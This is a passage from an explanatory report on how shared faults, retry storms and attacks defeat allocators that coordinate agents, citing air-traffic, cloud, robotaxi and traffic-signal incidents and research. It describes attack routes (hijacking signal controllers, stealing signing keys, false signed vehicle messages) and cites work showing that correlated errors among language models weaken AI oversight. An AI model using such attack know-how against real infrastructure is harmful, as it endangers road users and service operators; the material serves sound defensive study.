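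The panel accepted that the response had kept flying safe, but concluded that the design should have set the faulty plan aside. Its strongest argument concerns the handover to the backup. When the first unit failed, nobody could know whether the plan or the machine had caused the failure. Giving the backup the next plan in the queue would have helped to show which. If the backup processed that plan normally, the fault probably lay in the Los Angeles plan, which staff could then have entered by hand. If the backup failed on that plan too, shutting down would have been right. In discussions with the panel, the manufacturer agreed that with hindsight the designers should have ruled out sending the backup a plan that had already stopped the first unit.

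Hiring more staff instead would have been expensive. NATS calculated that it would need about 200 extra people, at £10.75 million a year, to do 80% of the program's work by hand during the seven busiest months. Seven to nine years of this staffing would cost as much as the incident did, and the program had run for almost five years before it failed. NATS also expected so much typing to introduce dangerous errors. The panel agreed that full manual cover was not worth the money, but recommended that NATS look for cheaper ways to keep more flights moving.

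### How shared faults defeat a backup

A common-cause failure is one fault that disables a part and its backup together. If two units each have a 0.001 chance of failing when needed, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. Common-cause failures raise that chance, so a backup is much less useful than the multiplication suggests.

The beta-factor model, which the engineer Karl Fleming introduced for nuclear plants in the 1970s, corrects this figure. It assumes that a fixed share of each unit's failures, written β, comes from causes that disable all the units at once. The rest strike each unit separately. If *p* is the chance that one unit fails, then the chance that both fail is about

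β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

With *p* = 0.001 and β = 10%, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is 0.00000081. Both units fail together about once in 10,000 times, a hundred times as often as the simple multiplication gives. Almost all of the risk comes from the first term, which adding a third unit would not reduce.

| Share of failures in common (β) | Two units both fail | Three units all fail |
|---|---|---|
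| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Once a system has two units, then, looking for what they share is usually better than buying a third. However, β is an average over very different kinds of fault. A broken power supply in one equipment room doesn't affect a unit in another, but a program that always does the same thing with the same input will fail in both rooms if both receive an input that triggers the fault. Both NATS and the manufacturer told the panel that the backup was mainly meant to cover hardware failures, where β was presumably low, but for the Los Angeles plan β was 100%.

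Shared data can have the same effect as shared software. On 11 January 2023 the FAA stopped all domestic departures in the United States for about an hour and a half after its NOTAM system failed. Pilots have to check the notices this system distributes about hazards such as closed runways before a flight. The FAA found that contractors had accidentally deleted files while trying to synchronise the main database with a backup. The outage delayed or cancelled more than 11,000 flights.

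A backup database is only useful if it copies changes from the main one, but it can copy mistakes too. The FAA later introduced a one-hour delay before changes reached one of its backups. The delay gives staff time to notice a mistake before it is copied, but anyone who switches to that backup may be missing the last hour's notices.

### Does a different backup fail differently?

The obvious remedy for a shared bug is to have another team write the backup. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Working separately from the same specification, students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simplified missile-defence problem. Knight and Leveson ran every version on the same million test cases.

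Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave the right answer more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the test cases, and eight failed together on two of them. Independent failures would have coincided far less often. Some of the programmers had made the same mistakes, and others had made different mistakes that showed up on the same difficult inputs.

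Having a separate team write the backup's software can still help. The rule about duplicate waypoints was in the specification for FPRSA-R, so a second team might well have implemented it. But a second team working from the same specification would have repeated any error in it, and a second version would also have cost more to write, connect and test. NATS told the panel that it uses different software in its most critical systems, such as radar and radio. Neither NATS nor the manufacturer knew of any air traffic service that did the same for flight plans.

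A company whose orchestrator is a language model can switch to a different one more easily, by sending its requests to another provider. This protects well against an outage at the first provider, provided the two don't depend on the same cloud company or gateway. It protects less well against the first model's mistakes, because the second model may make the same ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would agree only a third of the time.

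Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, tended to make more similar errors. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across different companies and architectures. Goel, Strüber and colleagues also found, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. Neither team tested models as allocators, and newer models may differ. Still, a company that picks the two best models as its orchestrator and backup shouldn't assume that their mistakes are independent.

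### What replicas do protect against

Many allocators run as replicas, copies that all keep the same list of grants. Two replicas are not enough if they have to work without outside help, because when the link between them breaks, neither can tell whether the other has crashed. If both carry on, they may grant the same resource to different agents. If both stop, the second copy has made the system less reliable, because a broken link can now halt it.

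A larger group avoids this by requiring enough replicas to agree before any grant takes effect. Suppose up to *f* of the *n* replicas may fail. The group can't wait for more than *n* − *f* replies, because the others may never come. Any two sets of *n* − *f* replicas share at least *n* − 2*f* members, and these shared members prevent conflicting grants.

If replicas fail only by crashing, one member in common is enough, because it has a record of the earlier grant. So *n* − 2*f* must be at least 1, and surviving *f* crashes takes at least 2*f* + 1 replicas. That is three replicas for one crash and five for two.

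A replica may also send false or contradictory answers because of a fault or because an attacker controls it. If up to *f* of the members in common may do this, at least one more is needed to report the truth. So *n* − 2*f* must be at least *f* + 1, which means the group needs 3*f* + 1 replicas to tolerate *f* faulty or compromised ones, or four replicas to tolerate one and seven to tolerate two. Miguel Castro and Barbara Liskov showed in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (1999) that such a group could be fast enough for everyday use.

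Replication can't guarantee that every agent gets an answer. If a network failure splits five replicas into groups of three and two, the group of three can keep issuing grants, but the group of two must stop issuing them. An agent that can reach only the smaller group has to stop, carry on or decide alone, even though the allocator is still serving the other agents.

More importantly, both formulas assume that no more than *f* replicas fail, but a shared bug can make more than *f* fail at once. Replicas usually keep their lists identical by processing the same requests in the same order, so a request that crashes one will crash the rest. If NATS had run seven copies of FPRSA-R in this way, the Los Angeles plan would have shut down all seven. To address this problem, Castro and Liskov recommended that replicas run different software under different administrators, but Knight and Leveson's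 results suggest that this would only reduce it.

The same limit applies to a team of AI agents that votes on decisions. Suppose there are four orchestrators, which should be enough to tolerate one that gives false answers, but two of them use one language model and two use another. If the first model misinterprets a task, two of the four votes can be wrong together, and the guarantee no longer holds. Four different models would help only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

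## Why can waiting agents keep the allocator from recovering?

When an allocator restarts after an outage, it has to handle requests from all the agents that have been waiting, many of which have sent more than one. If requests arrive faster than it can answer them, the outage continues even though nothing is broken any more.

### A one-minute fault

Suppose an allocator can handle 100 requests a second, normally receives 80, and stops for 60 seconds. If every agent sends its request once and waits, 4,800 requests are in the queue when the allocator restarts. New requests still arrive at 80 a second, which leaves capacity for only 20 a second from the backlog. Clearing it takes another 240 seconds, so the one-minute fault disrupts the service for five minutes in total.

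Most agents don't wait that long. Suppose each one gives up on a request after 10 seconds and sends it again, up to four times in all. An agent that asks just after the restart joins a queue at least 48 seconds long (4,800 requests at 100 a second), so it sends all four copies before the allocator reaches the first. If every agent does this, the load is 320 requests a second, so the queue grows by 220 a second and never clears. Engineers use the term "retry storm" for repeated requests that keep a service overloaded.

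The allocator stays busy answering requests whose senders have given up. Its late answers can also tie up the resource. Suppose a worker asks for a database record, gives up and asks again. The allocator leases the record in response to the first request, then refuses the second because the record is taken. The worker is locked out by its own abandoned request until the lease ends. To prevent this, the worker can put the same identifying number on every copy of a request, so the allocator recognises them as one.

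At 80 requests a second, a storm can use up the allocator's capacity with an average of 1.25 copies of each request, far fewer than four. Retries at several layers of software can produce far more copies. In the Pydantic example described earlier, one answer could take 18 requests, which would turn 80 a second into 1,440.

Developers keep retries because they work well against small, random faults. If one request in 100 fails by chance, a single retry leaves only one agent in 10,000 without an answer. Brooker, an engineer at AWS, writes that retries lower the everyday error rate but turn small outages into retry storms (2021).

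### Overload that outlasts its cause

Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) named the wider pattern in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*. In a metastable failure, an overload continues after its original cause is gone, because something in the system sustains it.

Bronson and colleagues distinguish three states. A stable system recovers from a shock without help. A vulnerable system also works normally, but a large enough shock will push it into the metastable state, where it stays until somebody restarts it or sharply cuts its load. With up to four copies of each request, the allocator above is stable only while its normal load is below 25 requests a second, since four times 25 is 100. At 80 it still works normally, but it is vulnerable.

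The Coder Cafe's *Metastable Failures* retells an example from the original paper. A database can handle 300 queries a second and receives 280. The application retries any query not answered within a second. A 10-second network fault doubles the load to 560 queries a second, and the load stays at that level after the network recovers.

The allocator would need a capacity of at least 320 requests a second to stay out of the vulnerable state at a normal load of 80, so three-quarters of its capacity would usually sit idle. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) write in *Metastable Failures in the Wild* that operators run vulnerable systems because doing so is more efficient. In *It Is OK to Be Metastable*, their co-author Aleksey Charapko recommends accepting the vulnerable state and working to make triggers less harmful.

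Huang and colleagues also searched more than 600 public incident reports for such failures and found 21, according to a talk by Huang (2022). The outages most commonly lasted four to ten hours, and engineers' errors triggered about 45% of them. Retries were by far the most common reason the overload continued. Huang and colleagues classed at least four of the 15 major AWS outages in a decade as metastable. These figures don't measure how common metastable failures are overall, because companies choose which incidents to publish and how much to explain. Brooker praises the 2021 paper but thinks it overstates its novelty, because people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew of similar failures.

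### Amazon's expired leases

In October 2025, one of Amazon's allocators overloaded itself by retrying its own work. The trouble began with DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services depend on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the fault to software that updates the database's network addresses in the company's Northern Virginia region.

Three copies of this program worked independently in separate groups of data centres, so that the failure of one would not stop the updates. On the night of 19 October, one copy was running unusually late and overwrote a newer list of addresses with an old one. It had checked that its list was current, but only before it started. Another copy was clearing out old lists at the time and deleted this one, which left the database with no address, so programs that needed it could no longer find it.

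Engineers restored the address after two hours and 37 minutes. By then the fault had spread to EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. EC2's manager program holds a lease on each physical machine that hosts them, and renews the lease by checking the machine every few minutes. The checks depended on DynamoDB, so leases across the region gradually expired. Virtual servers already running kept working, but EC2 could not start new ones on a machine without a lease.

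When the database returned, the manager tried to establish new leases across the whole fleet. The fleet was so large that the attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". Its engineers had no established procedure for it and tried several remedies. They then limited incoming requests and restarted some of the manager's computers, which emptied the queues.

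| Pacific time | Main problem for new servers | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. to 2:25 a.m. | The database had no address | Engineers restored it |
| 2:25 to 5:28 a.m. | Attempts to establish leases kept timing out | Limits on requests, and restarts |
| 5:28 to 10:36 a.m. | Network settings arrived late | Engineers reduced the load and the backlog cleared |
| 10:36 a.m. to 1:50 p.m. | Limits and some connection problems remained | Engineers gradually lifted the limits |

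More than 11 of EC2's 14 hours of trouble therefore came after engineers had repaired the original fault.

The late network settings also disrupted Amazon's load balancers, which share traffic among servers, test each server and stop using any that fail. New servers failed the tests until their network settings arrived, then passed, so they went in and out of service. The changing results overloaded the testing system, which then began taking whole groups of servers out of use. Engineers switched off this automatic response at 9:36 a.m. to bring the healthy servers back.

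### Google's policy check

Google Cloud's outage on 12 June 2025 began in Service Control, a program that decides whether a customer's request to a Google service is authorised and within quota. According to Google's incident report, the company had added a new kind of quota check two weeks earlier. It released the code region by region, but the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy was present, and no such policy existed at the time.

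Then a policy with blank fields entered the database. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region when it tried to read the blank fields. Each time it restarted, it read the same policy and crashed again. Rolling out the code gradually had not prevented this, because the data that triggered the fault reached every region at once.

Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and disabled the faulty code everywhere within about 40. Smaller regions recovered first, but in the large us-central1 region, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database holding the policies. Google acknowledged that Service Control lacked randomised waits between attempts, which would have spread the restarts out. Engineers had to limit how fast copies could start and move some traffic to other databases, and full recovery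 in us-central1 took up to two hours and 40 minutes.

Google also promised to let requests through when a Service Control check fails. This keeps customers working, but depending on which check has failed, a customer might exceed a quota or an intruder might get in. The fallback also works only if the failure is detected. Amazon's support website had a similar bypass, meant for when the system that checks account details did not respond successfully. During the October outage, that system returned invalid answers, so the website did not use the bypass and AWS locked out legitimate customers.

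### The November 2026 ground stop

A flood of messages can also overwhelm the network between an allocator and its agents. On 13 November 2026, radar and communications became unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude traffic over the United States. Hanson (2026) reports in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* that the trouble began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time and that the FAA halted departures nationwide until 8:15 p.m. It was the longest nationwide halt since 11 September 2001. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights but said the stop did not directly cause all of them.

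The problem was an unreliable network, not bad decisions by controllers. The network carries radar data to controllers and their clearances to pilots. Controllers reported intermittent signals on both the primary and backup lines, according to the Associated Press article *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). Keeping aircraft on the ground reduced the number that would need instructions over those lines.

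The flood was roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. In its early findings, the FAA identified the likely sources as a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris was installing new equipment. The network became stable once L3Harris blocked both sites. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that the flood had overwhelmed old Cisco equipment but the newer routers had stayed up, according to *FAA Air Traffic Ground Stop Investigation* (Burke, 2026).

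The parties disagree about why the flood started. L3Harris, which owns and runs the network, blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the recent replacement of a copper line with fibre. It has asked an unnamed router manufacturer to change its software. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) owns Juniper, which made the device installed in Arkansas. HPE says that the device "performed exactly as it was configured" and that another company makes the router awaiting new software, according to Burke's *L3Harris Technologies* (2026). HPE's chief executive, Antonio Neri, had already said that the device was not a router. In Burke's *CEO Antonio Neri Says HPE Circuit To Packet Device Worked ‘As Configured’* (2026), Neri adds that multicasting, an unnecessary feature that sends messages to many recipients at once, was switched on in the device.

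FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford gave a House committee the most detailed account of the events on 1 December. Technicians had failed to install the device on 21 October. When they returned on 13 November, it would not configure properly because of a fault in the main fibre line, which the technician did not know about. Bedford said the technician "ultimately forced it through", causing a flood that spread over a backup copper line. He called the underlying problem a design flaw that nobody had noticed until three elements combined.

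Duffy put more of the blame on L3Harris in Senate testimony the next day. He said the contractor had configured the device wrongly, creating a "loop of data", and had not monitored the network adequately. He also accepted that the FAA should have supervised the work better. The Department of Transportation then asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026). The company welcomed the investigation but disputed Duffy's claim that it had failed to hand over test logs.

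These accounts are partly compatible, since a bad line, an unnecessary feature and a mismatch between old and new equipment could all have contributed. It is less clear whether the failure was metastable. The network recovered once L3Harris cut off the two sites, which suggests that the failure depended on a continuing cause. But a loop that was started by the installation and kept sending messages afterwards would fit Bronson and colleagues' definition of metastability. The FAA has since disabled a function on more than 60 similar devices and paused further installations. Airways Magazine's *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop* found no announcement by 2 December that installations had resumed.

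### San Francisco without traffic lights

People can be the part of the system that becomes overloaded. A substation fire on 20 December 2025 cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many of its traffic lights. Driverless taxis from Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped at junctions with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask staff to confirm that they have understood the situation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout. But the blackout also caused a "concentrated spike" in requests for confirmation. A backlog built up, and some cars waited for answers in streets that were already congested. Waymo paused the service and told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in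 waves.

Waymo did not give the number of requests or the length of the delays, but a hypothetical fleet shows how requests for help can leave most cars waiting. Suppose staff can answer 10 requests a minute, and each of 500 cars normally needs help once every 100 minutes. The fleet then makes five requests a minute, half of what the staff can handle. Now suppose that in a blackout each car needs help after every 10 minutes of driving. The staff can help each car only once every 50 minutes, so each car drives for 10 minutes and waits for 40. At any moment, about 400 of the 500 cars are stopped.

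Doubling the staff would still leave about 300 cars waiting. If each car instead needed help only once every 50 minutes, the original staff could handle the demand. Waymo is taking the second approach by giving cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". It is also revising its emergency plans and training for first responders. The company introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was smaller. Fewer confirmations will mean less waiting, but also fewer chances for a person to catch a car's mistake.

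Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, doubts that a staff shortage fully explains the delays. Smith suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor methods of sorting, queueing and assigning requests may have made the delays spiral. Images from that day showed Waymo cars blocking one another. Answering requests in order of arrival would help little if the first car could not move until the tenth had. Smith is speculating about the cause, and also considers that the cars may have lost their wireless connection or rejected the advice they received.

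Other critics want regulators to act. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University said that companies should have to prove they can handle an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Missy Cummings of George Mason University called for federal rules that require backup remote operations. Both think companies should need further permits once their fleets pass a certain size. Such a threshold makes sense because a procedure that works for 50 cars may fail for 500, even if each car drives equally well.

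### Waiting, limiting and refusing

The simplest protection against a retry storm is exponential backoff, which makes agents wait longer after each failure, usually by doubling the delay. It does not work well alone, because agents that fail at the same time also retry at the same time. If 1,000 workers lose contact at the same moment and wait 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 seconds between attempts, all 1,000 will retry at 4, 12, 28, 60 and 124 seconds.

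A random delay spreads out the agents' retries. After each failure, the agent waits a random time between zero and a maximum, and the maximum doubles up to a limit. Random delays also help with routine work. Charapko (2024) describes an application in which every active client ran a resource-intensive database transaction at the same time each day, and the database stopped working.

Randomness doesn't reduce the total work, though. If the 4,800 agents in the first example return at random over 60 seconds, they add 80 requests a second to the usual 80, and the allocator can handle only 100. They have to spread their returns over at least 240 seconds to fit into its spare capacity of 20 requests a second. An agent may then wait for minutes after the allocator could have served it, and a newcomer may get an answer before an agent that has waited since the start.

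If the overload lasts long enough for every attempt to fail, agents will still send all four copies, only later. Developers therefore also need to limit the number of retries. If they allow retries to add no more than 10% to the normal load, the allocator receives at most 88 requests a second and clears the backlog in 400 seconds. However, some agents will then give up during a brief fault when one more attempt would have succeeded.

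Even then, an allocator that serves the oldest requests first will waste much of those 400 seconds. Agents still stop listening after 10 seconds, so every answer arrives too late until the queue falls below 1,000 requests, which takes more than five minutes. An admission limit avoids this by refusing new requests when the queue is full. With a maximum of 500 requests, no accepted request waits more than about five seconds. Agents whose requests are refused learn at once that they must use a fallback or try later.

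Refusing a request also takes processing time. Suppose a refusal takes a twentieth as long as a full answer. If 320 requests arrive a second, the allocator can answer about 88 and refuse the rest, which is enough to meet the real demand of 80. At 1,440 requests a second, it can answer only about 29, and at 2,000 it spends all its time refusing. A separate gateway can handle the refusals, but then all the agents depend on it too.

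Load shedding goes further and drops work that the allocator has already accepted or ranks as less important. The safest requests to drop are those whose senders have stopped waiting, which the allocator can identify if each request carries a deadline. Dropping or delaying anything else requires deciding which requests matter more. During the October outage, AWS held back background tasks in one service to serve requests that needed an immediate answer, and did not finish the delayed work until 2:15 p.m. It usually makes sense for an allocator to put renewals ahead of new requests, because an agent that loses its lease halfway through a job may leave the resource in an inconsistent state. But if renewals take up all the capacity, new agents never get access.

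Limits that people set by hand can also outlast the need for them. Amazon's manager had leases on all its machines again by 5:28 a.m., but the limits still caused errors for many customers who tried to start servers. Engineers did not begin to relax the limits until 11:23. Lifting them too early could have brought the overload back. AWS plans to adjust the limit on one of its systems automatically, based on the length of the queue.

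Engineers can look for these problems in advance. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines simulations, imitation services and mathematical models of queues to predict when a service is vulnerable. AWS already runs tests at scale and is adding tests of how its lease manager recovers. The size of such a test matters, because a manager with only ten leases to re-establish would probably finish long before any attempt timed out.

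## What can an attacker do through the allocator?

For an attacker, the allocator is usually a better target than individual agents because all the agents act on its grants. The attacker can take over the allocator, steal the key that makes its grants valid, or feed it false information while it runs normally.

| Route | Access the attacker needs | Possible harm | What may reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
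| Taking over the allocator | Its computer, its software or the network that controls it | Any grant or refusal that no separate safety device blocks | Strange grants, unless the attacker keeps them plausible |
| Stealing the key | A copy of the key | Forged grants for every resource that accepts the key | Use of a resource for which the allocator has no record of a grant |
| Feeding it false information | One sender or sensor that the allocator relies on | Grants that would be reasonable if the information were true | A mismatch with an independent observation |

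Feeding the allocator false information gives an attacker the least control but also requires the least access. It can be the hardest attack to trace, because the allocator issued the grant itself and its records look normal.

### Taking over the allocator

*Green Lights Forever* (Ghena, Beyer and colleagues, 2014) reports a test of the first route on working traffic signals in Michigan, with the road agency's cooperation. The agency connected its just under 100 signals by radio because they were spread over a wide area. The radio links were unencrypted, and the equipment still used its factory usernames and passwords. Anyone who got onto the network at one point could send commands to any junction.

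Each junction had its own controller, and the controllers did not coordinate directly. As in Dresner and Stone's design, a broken controller therefore affected only one junction. This separation did not protect against an intruder, who could reach every controller through the shared network.

An intruder could change the timings, freeze the lights or turn them all red, but a separate device called a conflict monitor, or malfunction management unit, stopped the intruder from giving conflicting streams of traffic a green light at the same time. The monitor sits between the controller and the lights. Physical wires on its circuit board mark which lights may be on together, so no command sent over the network can change the permitted combinations. If the controller signals any other combination, or makes a yellow or red light too short, the monitor overrides it and sets the lights flashing. All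 signal-controlled junctions have such a monitor, according to MARC's *OGL traffic signal basics* (2023), a guide from the Kansas City area's regional council.

The monitor doesn't check whether a safe combination of lights is also sensible, so it allows red lights in every direction and greens too short to let much traffic through. An attacker can also exploit the monitor by ordering a forbidden combination, which makes the junction flash until a technician visits to reset it. If an attacker did this at 100 junctions, and the agency had four crews that each needed half an hour per junction, the last junction would return to normal after twelve and a half hours.

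Flashing lights still warn drivers to take care. At the Michigan test junction, the lights flashed yellow on the main road and red on the side road, while TxDOT's *Traffic Signals Manual* calls for flashing red on all sides. The monitor therefore makes the most dangerous kind of compromise more like an outage, which human drivers can usually manage.

An attacker could also subtly worsen traffic-light timings, which Ghena and colleagues expected to be far harder to detect than turning every light red. The city of Boston calculated that better timings at 60 junctions would save $1.2 million a year, and worse timings could impose similar costs.

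When they reported the weaknesses, the controller's manufacturer replied that it had followed the industry standard and "it is that standard which does not include security". Their recommendations included encryption, new passwords and blocking unnecessary network traffic. They also advised designers to isolate safety hardware completely from the software it guards. In another product they had studied, an attacker who took over the software could use it to switch off the electronic safety controls.

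More recent controllers still have serious flaws. *A Systematic Security Analysis of Traffic Signal Controllers* (Gao and Liu, 2026) found 17 in three programs, two of which had been tested on real streets in Helsinki and Orlando. An attacker with network access but no password could trigger four of the flaws. One made the signals skip the yellow light, and another cut a pedestrian crossing period from ten seconds to five.

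Gao and Liu tested the software without the conflict monitor that a roadside cabinet would contain. A monitor like the one Ghena and colleagues describe in Michigan would probably have caught the missing yellow light, but they do not mention any check on pedestrian times.

The Orlando program, SCOPE, had a software equivalent of the monitor, a second controller meant to check the first. In one run the two disagreed in all 83 samples that Gao and Liu compared, yet the first controller kept reporting that its state was valid. When they shut down the second controller, the first kept its light green and reported no problem. The developers had written the two controllers in different programming languages, which can reduce shared bugs but doesn't help if the first controller doesn't act on a disagreement. After Gao and Liu corrected the code, losing the second controller turned all the lights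 red.

Passwords and permissions would not remove all of these flaws. In the Helsinki program, stopping and restarting the controller could turn a green light straight to red. Restricting who may send the restart command keeps strangers out, but an authorised engineer could cause the same change by restarting the controller. Seven of the 17 flaws appear in ordinary operation, without an attacker.

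### False green lights by radio

A conflict monitor protects the traffic lights, but a driverless car may also rely on a radio broadcast of their colours. An attacker who takes over the broadcast can mislead the car without changing the lights.

van der Ploeg, van de Sluis and colleagues (2023), in *SECREDAS*, describe a European project that demonstrated this scenario at a junction in Helmond, in the Netherlands. The broadcast tells approaching cars that every light is green, although some or all are really yellow or red. A program at the roadside checks the broadcast for greens that contradict one another. If it finds any, it warns nearby road users and asks the signal system to switch to flashing lights.

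The team acknowledges that it can't guarantee the second response, because the system that has to respond is the one under attack. The warning is more dependable, as long as the attacker has not also taken over the roadside unit that sends it. A human driver remained responsible for safety throughout the tests. Van der Ploeg and colleagues left measuring the defence's performance to future work.

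The check also works only if the attacker's message contradicts itself. Suppose the main road has a green light, but the attacker broadcasts that the side road has green and the main road has red. This message is consistent, so it passes the check. A driverless car from the side road could then enter the intersection at the same time as a human driver who is following the real lights.

Comparing the broadcast with the lights would reveal this. Iteris' *Process Signal Control Conflict Monitoring*, part of a US reference design for traffic systems, calls for that comparison. If the two disagree, the junction switches to flashing yellow and stops broadcasting. A car that needs the radio message then has to use a fallback, but it no longer receives a false green signal.

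### Stealing the key

Agents can keep using signed tokens during an outage because a database or mailbox checks the signature without contacting the allocator. For the same reason, an attacker who steals the signing key can forge grants that the allocator can neither record nor refuse.

In 2023 a hacking group linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read email belonging to 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and industry experts, described the attack in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

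The key dated from 2016 and was meant only for consumer accounts. Because of a flaw in Microsoft's checks, its email service also accepted the key for government and company accounts, which were much more valuable. Limits on what each grant can do, discussed later under design, work only if the resource enforces them.

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. The department had paid for more detailed logs than most customers received, and its staff had written their own alert for unusual mailbox access. The board found that Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key.

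Microsoft would normally have retired such an old key, but it replaced its consumer keys by hand and stopped doing so in 2021 after the procedure contributed to a major outage. Stopping reduced the risk of another such outage but left the allocator open to attackers using old keys.

Replacing a key can cause an outage because legitimate grants signed with the old key stop working along with any forged ones. Suppose 12,000 agents hold tokens when the allocator cancels its key, and the allocator has spare capacity for 20 requests a second. Issuing new tokens would take ten minutes, even if no agent asks twice. Accepting both keys for a day would avoid the rush, but anyone who had stolen the old key could keep forging grants during that day.

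Gateways attract thieves because they often hold a company's credentials for several model providers. In March 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway package. These versions searched users' computers for passwords and keys. According to the maintainers' security notice, the attacker bypassed the normal release process and uploaded them directly to the public index where developers get Python packages. The maintainers believed the attacker got in through a compromised security scanner in their build process.

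They added that their official ready-to-run version was not affected because it specified the exact version of each component to install. Developers who automatically installed the newest release had no such protection. A delay like the one the FAA added to its backup would have helped them, but it would also delay security fixes.

### Why a genuine message can be false

A signature can prove who sent a message, but it can't prove that the sender was truthful or correctly informed.

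A connected car can send a false message with a valid signature. The car's radio keeps its key in tamper-resistant hardware, so the key is difficult to steal. But the radio signs whatever speed and position it receives from the car's other systems. Van der Ploeg and colleagues explain that an attacker who controls the car's internal network can change those figures before they reach the radio, which then signs the false ones.

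A signed message can be wrong even without an attacker. A faulty satellite receiver can give a false position, and van der Ploeg and colleagues suggest that a bag of ice near a sensor could make a car warn others of slippery roads in midsummer. An owner might also misreport a car's position to get through a junction sooner, but that problem belongs with the discussion of misallocation.

*Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, 2026) simulated how false messages affect cars that react to one another's messages. Of 1,870 vehicles, 374 sent false messages in each attack and 150 others could act on what they received. In one encounter, a stationary car reported a speed of 46 metres per second (about 166 kilometres an hour), and the car behind accelerated and hit it.

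Collisions rose most with false reports about speed and movement, from 66 in normal traffic to 105, but the evidence that the attack caused the whole rise is weak. Only 17 of the 105 collisions involved a car that was acting on a false message at the time, the researchers ran each case once, and four of the nine types of attack had fewer collisions than normal traffic. The researchers also switched off the simulator's check for a safe following speed whenever a car was acting on a message, and real cars with a working check might have braked.

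Gaber and colleagues also recorded a false message indirectly affecting a second car. A stationary attacker claimed to be accelerating, so the car behind, car A, began to move. Car A then truthfully reported its movement, and car B moved off in response. Rejecting every false message sent to car B would not have prevented this, because the message it acted on was true.

### One false report at a traffic signal

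An allocator that combines reports from more than a hundred cars can still be vulnerable to a single false one. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2018) found this in *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*, a study of I-SIG, a system developed for the US Department of Transportation. Cars send their positions and speeds by radio to I-SIG, which uses them to set how long each light stays green. In tests at real junctions in Arizona and California, I-SIG had cut total delay by 26.6%.

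Chen and colleagues assumed that every message carried a valid signature and that one car, perhaps parked at a nearby petrol station, sent false data about its own movement. They tried the possible false reports on 873 snapshots of simulated traffic. The most damaging report raised total delay by an average of 68.1%, which made I-SIG worse than an ordinary signal. If drivers lose 100 hours at an ordinary signal, they lose 73.4 hours with I-SIG and 123.4 hours when I-SIG receives the false report.

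The cause was a shortcut in the planning. I-SIG plans in stages, and with the default of two, each light gets only one turn, in which the planner tries to serve every car in its data. If one car appears likely to arrive very late, the planner holds the light green for it while everyone else waits. With more stages, it could leave the late car for the next turn.

The developers used two stages because the roadside computer had to finish each plan within about five to seven seconds. Planning three stages took more than three seconds, which they considered too risky. When vehicles reported honestly, two-stage plans caused only 6.5% more delay than five-stage plans. Meeting a deadline can force designers to use a simpler plan that is easier to manipulate. Zhong, Nejad and Lee's complaint that studies of junction managers set no deadline for computation therefore matters for security as well as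 speed.

Five stages reduced the average damage in the snapshots to 11.5%, but only when every car had a radio. When some cars have no radio, I-SIG estimates their positions. It treats the furthest stationary car that reports its position as the end of a queue and fills the gaps in its estimate with cars that have no radio. One false report can therefore add a long queue of nonexistent cars to the estimate.

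Chen and colleagues then simulated a real junction for an hour at a time, using traffic counts from their own video recording. The attacker could now keep sending false reports but had only a few seconds to choose each one.

| Cars with radios | Extra delay, two-stage plans | Extra delay, five-stage plans |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.7% | 4.8% |
| 75% | 61.7% | 181.6% |
| 50% | 64.2% | 193.3% |
| 25% | 46.2% | 133.2% |

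The change nearly solved the problem when every car had a radio, but made it two to three times worse when only some did. A five-stage planner can postpone cars to a later turn, and it may postpone the same cars repeatedly. Queues in the left-turn lanes grew until they blocked the lanes beside them. In a run where 75% of cars had radios, 22% of the cars arriving on one approach during the jam needed more than seven minutes for a trip that normally took half a minute.

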